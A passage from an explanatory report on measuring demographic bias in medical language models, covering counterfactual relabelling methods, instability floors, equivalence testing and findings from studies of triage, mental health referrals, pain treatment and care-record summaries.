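| 2,000 | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | Different, and possibly by enough to matter |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 1.4 to 2.6 | Different, but by too little to matter |

The first two rows have the same observed difference, but only the larger test supports a claim of equal treatment. Like the test in the first row, a test of ChatGPT Health, described later, had intervals too wide to support that claim.

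The choice of margin is a medical judgment. A three-point difference might be acceptable for offering a routine follow-up but not for sending someone with chest pain to hospital. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two groups will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

### The order of steps

A sound analysis makes most of its decisions before the main test begins.

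1. Choose the main comparison, the decision to score and the smallest difference that would matter to patients.
2. Measure the instability floor for that decision in a pilot, at the settings patients will encounter. Include enough varied cases for the estimate to be usable.
3. Calculate how many cases the test needs, allowing for the floor and the number of comparisons.
4. Write the counterfactual pairs and paraphrases that change a similar amount of text. Have a clinician check that the paraphrases keep the medical meaning.
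5. Run the original, edited and reworded prompts in random order, and record the time of each run. If the company updates the model partway through, the change will then affect all versions about equally.
6. Combine repeated answers into one figure per case, such as the share of runs in which the model escalated the patient.
7. Calculate the signed difference and its confidence interval across cases, and correct for the number of comparisons. Report the flip rate beside the floor for both versions and the paraphrase baseline.
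8. Compare the interval with the margin, and call the result inconclusive if it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

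## What have tests that relabel the same written case found?

In 2023 Zack and colleagues released an early test of GPT-4, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 as *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. Several later studies reused its tasks. They asked the model to write example patients for medical teaching, list likely diagnoses, plan treatment, and judge statements about a patient. For the last three tasks, they used written cases and changed the patient's race and sex while keeping the medical details the same.

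For the teaching task, the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a typical patient with a given disease and compared the results with real patients, rather than using counterfactual pairs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated this design with three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. According to their summary of the earlier results, GPT-4 described too many men with diseases that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19, and too few Hispanic and Asian patients overall. It also exaggerated some links between disease and ethnicity, such as the link between hepatitis B and being Asian. The Chinese models also misrepresented patients. For example, 79% of the people with high blood pressure that Ernie described were men, compared with about 42% in China.

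In the other tasks, changing the patient's race or sex altered some of GPT-4's lists of diagnoses, and its plans included more expensive procedures for some groups than for others. But Liu and colleagues note that the diagnoses did not consistently favour any group, and that race had no significant effect on referrals.

The results were also hard to reproduce. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) reran two of the tasks on eight models, including GPT-4. In one task the models rated statements about patients, and in the other they decided whether each patient needed a specialist or advanced imaging. Neither task produced a significant difference by race and sex. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because some models gave almost everyone the same answer. GPT-4 recommended a specialist and a scan for most patients,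 while Google's Gemma recommended a scan for at most 2.8% of any group.

### A thousand emergency cases in 32 versions

Omar and colleagues published a far larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how they ran nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions, including a control with no label and 31 that labelled the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, high-income or transgender.

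The models answered four questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, which tests the patient needed (none, basic tests, an X-ray or advanced imaging), where treatment should take place (at home, under observation, on a ward or in intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared each model's answers with its answers to the control and with a baseline from physicians. The control shows whether a label changes the answer, and the baseline helps show whether the changed answer is better or worse.

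Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The largest effect was on mental health assessments, which models recommended for patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, instead describes this as six to seven times the rate in other groups. Models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. The main differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

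The effects on urgency were probably much smaller. The clearest figures come from the preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which used only 500 synthetic cases and 23 groups. Labelling a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the average urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels significantly changed triage in two of the nine models, testing in four, treatment in seven and mental health assessment in all nine.

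Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times to check that their results were repeatable. This kind of check can show that a group's average is stable, but many individual answers can still change between runs. Suppose a model recommends an assessment for 20% of 1,000 patients. If every patient has an independent 20% chance of getting the recommendation on each run, the total will usually stay between 17.5% and 22.5%, yet about 32% of patients will get a different answer on a second run. If the model recommends the assessment for the same 200 patients every time, the total is also 20% and no answer changes. The average is enough for comparing groups, but the difference between these two models matters to a patient who asks only once.

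### Mental health referrals

Later tests with similar labels found even larger effects on mental health screening. *New model old risks* tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended screening for 100% of patients, while the older GPT-4o had recommended it for 41–73% of patients in comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the test to OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. Its decisions about triage, tests and treatment were consistent across 20 labels. But it recommended mental health screening in 9% of answers about unlabelled patients, compared with 22–24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78–87% for unhoused patients.

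One explanation is that triage and treatment follow fairly explicit rules based on symptoms, while details about a broken wrist are little help in deciding whether to screen for depression, so the model may rely on the label instead. Some of the extra screening could be medically reasonable, since some of these groups have higher rates of mental illness, but a rise from 9% to over 78% because of one word is hard to justify that way.

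Two studies in other specialties found effects in different directions. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on 100 synthetic cases of bowel and stomach complaints. Each case appeared with each of 33 patient labels and once without a label, as a control. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 for a label would mean they referred about 27% of patients with that label.

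*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design to test twelve models on 100 synthetic cases of dizziness. Here the labels made a mental health referral less likely, by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women, 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients in general.

The studies share two researchers and use the same number of labels, so the difference probably comes from the cases, the models or the wording of the question. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so models may already have referred many of the unlabelled patients. (The control rate must have been at least 12.2%, because it fell by that much.) A label such as "homeless" may then have shifted a model's answers towards other causes, such as dehydration. This is a guess, but it fits Tessler and colleagues'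 finding that the differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

A model that refers too many homeless patients with one complaint may not do the same with another, so a hospital would have to test each complaint separately.

### Money, housing and insurance

Labels about a patient's social circumstances often changed answers more than labels about race. The clearest evidence comes from the October 2026 audit of children's triage by Aljohani and colleagues, which added one line at a time to 352 real cases. The table shows how often adding each line changed the urgency level that Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, gave the case. The last column shows the difference between the two percentages.

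| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points less urgent |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 points less urgent |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 13.1 points more urgent |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 12.8 points less urgent |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 5.4 points more urgent |
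| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.4 points less urgent |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 8.2 points more urgent |

The net changes for White and Black children differ by 0.3 points, but those for children with stable and unstable housing differ by about 31 points. The flip rate alone would not have shown the housing difference, because each housing line changed about 18% of answers. The model changed its answers even though the prompt instructed it to ignore such details.

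As in Omar and colleagues' study, signs of disadvantage made the model treat patients as more urgent. But it also treated children with stable homes as less urgent than when the same case had no label. If the unlabelled rating was right, the model would make some of these children wait too long.

The flip rate varied widely between models. Across all the added lines, including some that could be medically relevant, such as arriving by ambulance, it was 16.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 41.2% for a much larger medical model, MedGemma-27B. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on triage cases, its flip rate fell to 5.3%. To check that it hadn't just learned to ignore added lines, they also added lines describing medical emergencies. When the line said that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model raised the urgency in every case, and the original model did so in 86% of cases.

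Insurance had the most consistent effect in the Chinese study. Liu and colleagues took 19 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and wrote 32 versions of each, covering every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They ran each version 25 times on all three models. The models recommended sending the patient to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often if the patient had no insurance. The gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though it came mostly from one model, Qwen. The equivalent gaps were 1.1 points for ethnic minorities and 0.8 points for low income.

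Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat, which would reflect how some Chinese hospitals deal with patients who may not be able to pay. In Zack and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 tended to refer patients to specialists or better-equipped hospitals. A referral can therefore mean better or worse care, and a count of referrals doesn't distinguish between them.

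The largest effect in the Chinese study involved education. In one case, the experts' preferred diagnosis was an anxiety or panic attack. Qwen listed this among its top three diagnoses in 98.3% of answers when the patient had only been to primary school, but in 30.8% when the patient had been to university. Averaged over the three models, the figures were 53.3% and 31.8%, so Qwen accounted for almost the entire gap.

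The studies conflict on scans. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, but the models in the dizziness study recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients than for unlabelled ones. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in imaging for any trait. The evidence that models react to a patient's wealth is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reserve expensive tests for the rich.

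### Race and sex

Race and sex also change answers, but often without a consistent direction. In the Chinese study, the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis significantly differently depending on at least one trait in 11 of the 19 cases. The ranking changed with sex in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two.

But the changes were small, and some diagnoses moved up the ranking while others moved down. In a case of acid reflux, the models ranked reflux lower for men than for women (average rank 4.0 against 3.2) and a blood clot in the lung higher (5.7 against 6.4). Across all the diagnoses experts had listed, the significant differences averaged less than half a place. Each comparison involved 1,200 answers per group about a single case, so even a slight shift could be statistically significant. A significant difference in one case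 is also weak evidence of how the model would treat other patients.

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,600 nursing plans from GPT-4, all for one scenario in which a nurse fails to insert a drip into a heart patient, who becomes upset and insults the nurse. The researchers wrote 96 versions of the patient, varying sex, age, income, education and urban or rural home, and ran each version 100 times. They did not vary race.

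GPT-4 included measures to manage safety and risk in about 94% of the plans for men and 85% of those for women. Two experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans and gave those for men a safety score 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale. The model may associate angry men with danger more than it does angry women. If so, the result might not apply to calm patients.

Age had larger effects. GPT-4 was 62% more likely to mention family support for patients over 65, which may be sensible. Income had mixed effects. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to include changes to the patient's surroundings, but the nurses rated them 0.33 points more complete than plans for middle-income patients. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces social biases, but only some of these differences clearly disadvantage the groups that usually receive worse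 care.

### Exam questions with a label or a life story

Exam questions have an official answer, so a tester can see whether relabelling makes a model less accurate. *DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, Moon and colleagues, 2024), an early set of relabelled questions, swapped the patient's gender in 1,041 licensing-exam questions and added a line about ethnicity to 1,068. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove questions in which the trait could affect the answer. GPT-4o answered about 88.2% of questions correctly when the patient was a woman and 87.6% when the patient was a man. Four of the five models showed no significant differences by gender or ethnicity.

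The exception was Llama3-8B, a small model whose accuracy fell from 35.1% to 29.2% when the added line described the patient as African. Its accuracy also changed significantly with every other ethnic label, including "Caucasian", so at least part of the effect may come from adding any such line.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in *AMQA*. They wrote six versions of each of 801 exam questions, describing the patient as White, Black, male, female, high-income or low-income, making 4,806 questions in 2,403 counterfactual pairs. GPT-4.1 was 10.9 to 14.9 percentage points more accurate for the privileged group, depending on the trait, and Qwen-Max was 24.7 to 29.1 points more accurate. A later version, renamed *FairMedQA*, tested twelve models and found gaps of 3 to 19 points.

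These gaps are so large because of how the researchers wrote the questions. They had one model invent a patient background intended to provoke bias and a second work it into the case, rather than just changing a label. They then tested the new version on GPT-4o-mini, and if it didn't trigger bias, the first model could revise the background up to twice. The gaps show how far a deliberately misleading description can push a model, and they probably overestimate the effect of an ordinary patient record.

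Some of the backgrounds also change the medical question. In one case, a man with bladder cancer loses some hearing after chemotherapy, and the question is how the responsible drug works. Answering it requires recognising the drug as cisplatin, a standard treatment for this cancer that can damage hearing. In the White version, the man is heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb and was treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre. In the Black version, he is bisexual, lives in a poor area and was treated at a community clinic, and his insurance ruled out certain standard treatments. The insurance restriction is a reason to doubt that he received cisplatin, so GPT-4o's different answers to the two versions are poor evidence of racial bias.

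Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked the questions for problems like this and edited fewer than 100. With a simple swap of race or sex, as in the test by Benkirane and colleagues, the gaps for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 0.5 to 4.2 points. With the invented backgrounds, they were 14 to 20 points, so for these two models the added story mattered far more than the label.

### Which studies measured the instability floor

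Many of these studies ran each prompt several times, which is enough to calculate an instability floor.

| Study | Written cases | Runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues (2025), emergency care | 1,000 | Five, in a check on 100 cases |
| Levartovsky and colleagues, gastroenterology | 100 | One |
| Tessler and colleagues, dizziness | 100 | Ten |
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese models | 19 | 25 |
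| Bai and colleagues, nursing | 1 | 100 |
| Rawat and colleagues, exam questions | 1,041 for gender, 1,068 for ethnicity | Five |
| Aljohani and colleagues, children's triage | 352 | Five, in a check without added lines |

Only Aljohani and colleagues clearly used the repeats to report a floor for each model. The other studies mostly used them to make their averages more precise. The missing floor matters mainly for claims about how often a label changes an individual patient's answer.

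In the nursing study, GPT-4's plans for the same patient must have varied a lot. It mentioned pain and medication in 48% of all plans, and the rate didn't vary much between kinds of patient, so nearly half the time, only one of two plans for the same patient would have included the topic. The 33% increase in this topic for elderly patients is therefore real as an average for this scenario, but a single plan would show very little about how the model treats the elderly.

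In the triage audit, Qwen2.5-7B had a floor of zero, but adding that the patient spoke English changed 19.0% of its answers. None of these studies compared its labels with a matched paraphrase, so their flip rates probably overstate how much the models respond to the trait itself.

The published studies may also overstate how common bias is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 22 of 24 studies reported bias, but warned that researchers are less likely to publish negative results.

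## Do models treat pain differently by race and sex?

Pain has no objective marker, so doctors have to judge it from what patients say and do, which leaves room for assumptions about the patient. Researchers have documented for decades that doctors undertreat pain in minority patients, so a model would be expected to do the same if it copied doctors. Since 2021, several teams have tested successive models for this bias. The earliest test found significant differences by race and sex, and the latest found almost none.

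### How doctors treat pain

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller, and Hispanic patients 30% less likely. False beliefs about biology may be one cause. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, half of the White medical trainees accepted untrue claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower.

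The gap also depends on the diagnosis. *Racial, Ethnic, and Language-Based Inequities in Inpatient Opioid Prescribing by Diagnosis* found that, overall, Asian and Latinx hospital patients received fewer opioids than white patients, while the difference between Black and white patients was not significant. But Black patients did receive fewer opioids than white patients for conditions that typically cause pain, such as pancreatitis.

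The evidence on sex is less consistent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid although their pain scores were similar. In another study, clinicians rated simulated patients with back pain. The female clinicians, but not the male ones, favoured antidepressants and mental health referrals more for women than for men.

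Fewer opioids can also mean better care, because the drugs are addictive. A test therefore needs cases in which an opioid is clearly appropriate.

### Q-Pain and the first differences

Logé and colleagues built Q-Pain from 50 vignettes that a clinician wrote about patients who should receive an opioid. There are ten vignettes for each of five kinds of pain, and each has slots for the patient's name, race, gender and pronouns. In one, a 62-year-old with a history of lung cancer develops sudden back pain while cooking breakfast, and a scan shows that the cancer has broken a vertebra. The researchers ask the model whether it would offer hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and if so whether the dose should be low (0.5 mg) or high (1 mg).

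The researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT. These models had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, so the researchers put three solved examples before each case. Combining the 50 vignettes with four races and two genders gave 400 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "No", which meant refusing the drug. The table shows GPT-3's average probability of refusal.

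| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Black | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| White | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The largest gap, between Black women and White men, is 1.8 percentage points. Logé and colleagues report it in relative terms, as Black women being 7% more likely to be refused. Of the 28 possible comparisons between groups, 13 were significant after Bonferroni correction.

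GPT-3's probability of refusing a patient the drug never exceeded 37%, so at temperature zero it would have offered the drug to everyone. A tester who recorded only its answers, and not their probabilities, would have found a flip rate of zero. The type of pain affected the probability of refusal much more than the patient's group did. The average probability was 29.1% for acute pain unrelated to cancer and 22.4% for chronic cancer pain.

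GPT-2, by contrast, mostly disadvantaged Asian men. It was 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to refuse pain treatment to Asian men than to Hispanic men. Both models sometimes called the patient "Patient C", the name of a patient in the solved examples, mostly when the patient had an Asian name. GPT-2's results may therefore partly reflect names that were rare in its training data.

Logé and colleagues suggested that later studies add a neutral comparison, such as describing the patient as "green" or "short", to check whether the models were simply inconsistent across prompts.

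### The same test with harmless edits

*Compared to What?* reports a check of this kind on GPT-2, though not on GPT-3. It first repeated the original 2021 experiment and largely reproduced the differences. Five of the 28 comparisons were significant after correction, compared with seven in 2021, and Asian men again fared worst.

They then made two harmless edits. One was a paraphrase that changed about as much text as switching groups did, and the other added the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." For four of the five significant differences between groups, the matching paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusal. The added sentence did so for all five. The paraphrase had a significant effect in 18 of all 28 comparisons after correction, so GPT-2 responded more consistently to rewording than to race and gender.

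This weakens the case that GPT-2 was responding to race in particular, but two significant effects can differ in size or direction. A hospital using GPT-2 would still have refused Asian men more often, whatever the reason.

The paper therefore also compares the effects of race and rewording directly, using male patients only. It tests whether GPT-2 and two much newer Qwen3 models give Black or Asian men lower odds of treatment than White men. Only one of the 12 tests was significant. GPT-2 gave Asian men lower odds when the baseline was the added sentence, but not when it was the paraphrase. All six estimates for Black men were in the direction of more treatment, but the tests were designed to detect only less treatment. The harmless edits may also have caused some of this difference by making treatment less likely in the baseline.

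In their 2024 study, Poulain and colleagues had already asked eight models a yes-or-no question about pain medication for Q-Pain's cases. According to *Compared to What?*, they found no significant overall bias.

### GPT-4 and Gemini

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (2024), Young, Enichen and colleagues took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache or muscle and bone pain from MIMIC-IV and removed all mentions of race and sex. They then wrote 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes, and gave all 480 to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings, the choice of opioid, its dose or its place in the treatment plan.

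The two models differed from each other, however. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 most often rated pain as severe, while Gemini most often rated it as moderate. Yet Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's.

Young and colleagues concluded that the models do not favour any group, but the study was too small to show that. Each model gave only 80 answers for each racial group. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 15 percentage points if a model recommends a strong opioid a third of the time and the analysis treats the answers as independent.

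*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) ran Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. In the original experiment, 222 trainees rated the pain of one Black and one White patient, then judged 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false. The researchers gave the models the same tasks, along with each trainee's age, sex and training year. Gemini accepted 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

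Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall. But raters with more false beliefs were less likely to give a Black patient a high pain rating, and this link did not differ detectably between humans and models. The strength of the link is very uncertain (odds ratio 0.09, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's press release *All Too Human* (2024) contradicts the paper by stating that humans and models underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board".

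### Labels and names in 24 configurations

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026, is the largest test of recent models on Q-Pain. Young and Matthews (not the Young who led the MIMIC-IV study) ran two experiments, each with four races and two sexes, and compared every other group with White men.

In the first, four small downloadable models answered questions about six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The researchers drafted the cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

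In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A model that copied the number would give every group equal ratings even if it were biased, so the researchers replaced the number with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room.

The researchers signalled race and sex with either a label or a name, using two names per group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Most of that difference came from one name, Greg Baker, whose average rating of 7.67 was the lowest of all 16 names. The other White man, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, within the range of the remaining names. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of one name for a bias by race or sex.

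The researchers also paired answers by seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes, so that less of the difference between two answers would come from chance. With labels, Gemma changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when only the seed changed, in 5.7% when only the patient changed, and in 19.3% when both did. So changing the patient had little effect beyond the model's ordinary instability. In the second experiment, sharing seeds made no difference for half of the configurations that accepted seeds, including all those that wrote out long reasoning before answering.

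No difference in the first experiment was significant after correction.

The second experiment covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller than their makers' best models. All 24 configurations answered the six cases, and 17 of them also answered the 50 Q-Pain cases, with ten names per group. The two experiments together produced 58,080 answers.

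Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the second experiment, and none remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all of them. When they corrected only within each set of seven comparisons that shared a configuration, cue and outcome, six of the 1,386 remained significant. All six used labels on the Q-Pain cases and favoured Black patients.

| Configuration | Answer | Patient | Difference from White man |
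|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Pain rating | Black man | 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black man | 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black man | 10 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black woman | 10 percentage points more often |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | Pain rating | Black woman | 0.16 points higher |
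| Beam, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black woman | 0.17 points higher |

These six results could be false alarms. They came from five of the 102 such sets on the Q-Pain cases, and the correction allows a false alarm in up to 5% of sets, or about five. But false alarms would not usually all favour the same group, and most configurations showed the same pattern. With labels, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' on average, typically by 0.03 points. With names, 12 did, typically by 0.02 points. The weaker pattern with names fits the earlier suggestion that labels trigger guarded answers, but Young and Matthews did not test that explanation. Differences between women and men had no consistent direction.

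### Why six cases are too few

Almost half of the 1,386 comparisons could never have been significant after correction. To test a difference, the researchers averaged the answers for each case, which left six differences between, for example, Black women and White men. If the patient's group had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so there would be 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The strongest possible evidence is that all six have the same sign. Two of the 64 patterns meet that condition, so

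smallest possible p = 2 / 64 ≈ 0.031

With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 2⁶ ≈ 0.03. This is below 0.05, but when seven groups are each compared with White men, the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.007. Asking the models about the same six cases more often would not help, because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of cases. At least nine cases are needed, since 2 / 2⁹ ≈ 0.004.

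The six cases account for 672 of the comparisons, so almost all the evidence comes from the 714 on Q-Pain. But leaving out the six cases would not have changed the result, because none of the 714 would have been statistically significant even after correcting for only 714 tests.

### What the 2026 study could rule out

The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings. Equivalence tests ruled out differences of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons, partly because the ratings depended almost entirely on the case. One small model, Llama 3.2, gave every patient the same rating within each of the six cases, which is little evidence of how it would rate a less clear-cut case.

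The results for opioids are less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the tests ruled out a gap of more than ten percentage points in offering an opioid, but they ruled out a gap of more than five points in only 170. For high doses, they ruled out a five-point gap in 118.

Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men, which left little room to detect a bias. Because an opioid is the right answer in every Q-Pain case, the test can't show whether a model gives some groups opioids they should not have.

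Young and Matthews used one prompt wording per set of cases and required short, structured answers, so the results may not hold for longer notes or free-text advice. They preregistered neither experiment and wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first experiment. This makes the study exploratory, though it matters less for a null result than for a surprising difference.

The choice of model and how it was run affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's group did. With the same Q-Pain cases and a White man as the patient, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The clinician who wrote the cases recommended the low dose in all 50. A copy of Gemma 3 that a company ran at higher numerical precision recommended the high dose 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The two copies also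 ran on different software, so precision may not be the cause. A hospital that tests one copy of a model can't assume that another copy will recommend the same doses.

### More opioids for homeless patients

One large study, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), found differences in opioid advice. It gave ten models 1,000 model-written cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients. Each case had 33 versions that labelled the patient's group and one without a label. The models' pain scores were almost identical across groups, but every case stated the patient's own score, so the models may have copied it.

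For pain unrelated to cancer, the odds of an opioid recommendation were 1.73 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabelled patients, and 1.61 times as high for White homeless patients. The models recommended opioids for 41% of Black homeless patients and 38% of unlabelled patients, a difference of only about three percentage points. The odds ratios describe the effect within a given case, and in most cases the symptoms probably determined the recommendation regardless of the label.

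Homelessness explains more of this result than race does, since the effect was nearly as large for White homeless patients. The extra opioids may not be a benefit, because the same models rated homeless patients as more likely to misuse drugs and less likely to follow treatment, yet did not recommend correspondingly closer monitoring.

This does not contradict Young and Matthews, who did not test housing. Their study was also too small to reliably detect a three-point difference. It had 150 answers per group for each configuration and cue, while Omar and colleagues had 5,000 per group for each type of pain.

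Liu and colleagues found a small difference by sex, in the same direction as in emergency departments. In two of their cases, the Chinese models agreed more with statements about treating the patient's pain when the patient was a man (4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case, 3.24 and 3.07 in the other).

### Did the models change, or the tests?

Both the models and the methods changed, and the studies only partly separate their effects. The re-run of GPT-2 isolates the effect of better methods because it used the same model. Most of the original differences reappeared at least weakly, but the comparison with harmless edits made race a less convincing explanation for them. GPT-3's gap between Black women and White men has not been checked this way.

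The 2026 null result also doesn't show that newer models have lost GPT-3's bias, because the study could have missed a gap as small as GPT-3's in many of the models it tested. GPT-3's largest gap was 1.8 points in the probability of refusal. Young and Matthews counted answers instead of measuring probabilities, and often could not rule out a gap of five points.

The direction of the differences is better evidence that models have changed. GPT-3 was slightly more likely to refuse opioids to Black patients than to White ones, while most of the recent configurations rate Black patients' pain very slightly higher. The Qwen3 results, which do use probabilities, also show no sign that the models undertreat Black men. Recent models therefore don't seem to repeat doctors' undertreatment of Black patients' pain, at least in short written cases with a clear need for treatment. It is still unclear whether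 small gaps in opioid decisions remain. Researchers could test this by running the Q-Pain cases on current models with several names per group, recording the probability of each answer, and comparing the changes with those from matched paraphrases.

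## What have tests on real patient records found, and why are they harder to read?

Real records contain irrelevant details, gaps and the opinions of whoever wrote them, which cases written for tests mostly lack. Some researchers change one patient trait in each record, as in *DeVisE* and the study of pain treatment with MIMIC-IV cases. Others leave the records unchanged and compare different groups of patients.

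### Early tests that changed a patient's race

Hanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the details of 100 real visits by patients with HIV. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that they entered each visit four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. They compared how positive, subjective and easy to read the resulting texts were. Measures like these can show that a model writes more coldly to one group, but not that it recommends worse treatment.

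Yang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given real cases, projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. The models may have been proposing more care for White patients or correctly predicting that hospitals spend more on them. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Care records with the sex swapped

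When social workers in England assess an older person for care, they write a short portrait of the person's needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 of these portraits from one London council and used Meta's Llama 3 to write a version of each with the person's sex swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Rickman left out portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

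Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Its summaries contained 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a condition, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's illnesses rather than making up men's.

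Gemma's summaries mentioned more illness in men than in women. Councils allocate care by need, so women could receive less care if their summaries understate how ill they are. The mentions of illness also made the summaries of men score as more negative in tone, so a tester who measured only tone might have concluded that Gemma was biased against men.

Rickman did not test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. The word totals also count each record six times, once for each length, which makes the differences in the totals look more certain than they are. Llama 3 had rewritten all the records before the test, which may have helped it summarise them consistently.

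### Swapping sex in emergency triage

The flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in the first section come from Young and Matthews, who built 9,346 counterfactual pairs from emergency visits in MIMIC-IV. Each prompt lists the patient's complaint, vital signs, pain score and medicines from the database, along with an invented first name. It contains no clinicians' notes and leaves out much of what a triage nurse would notice, such as whether the patient is struggling to breathe.

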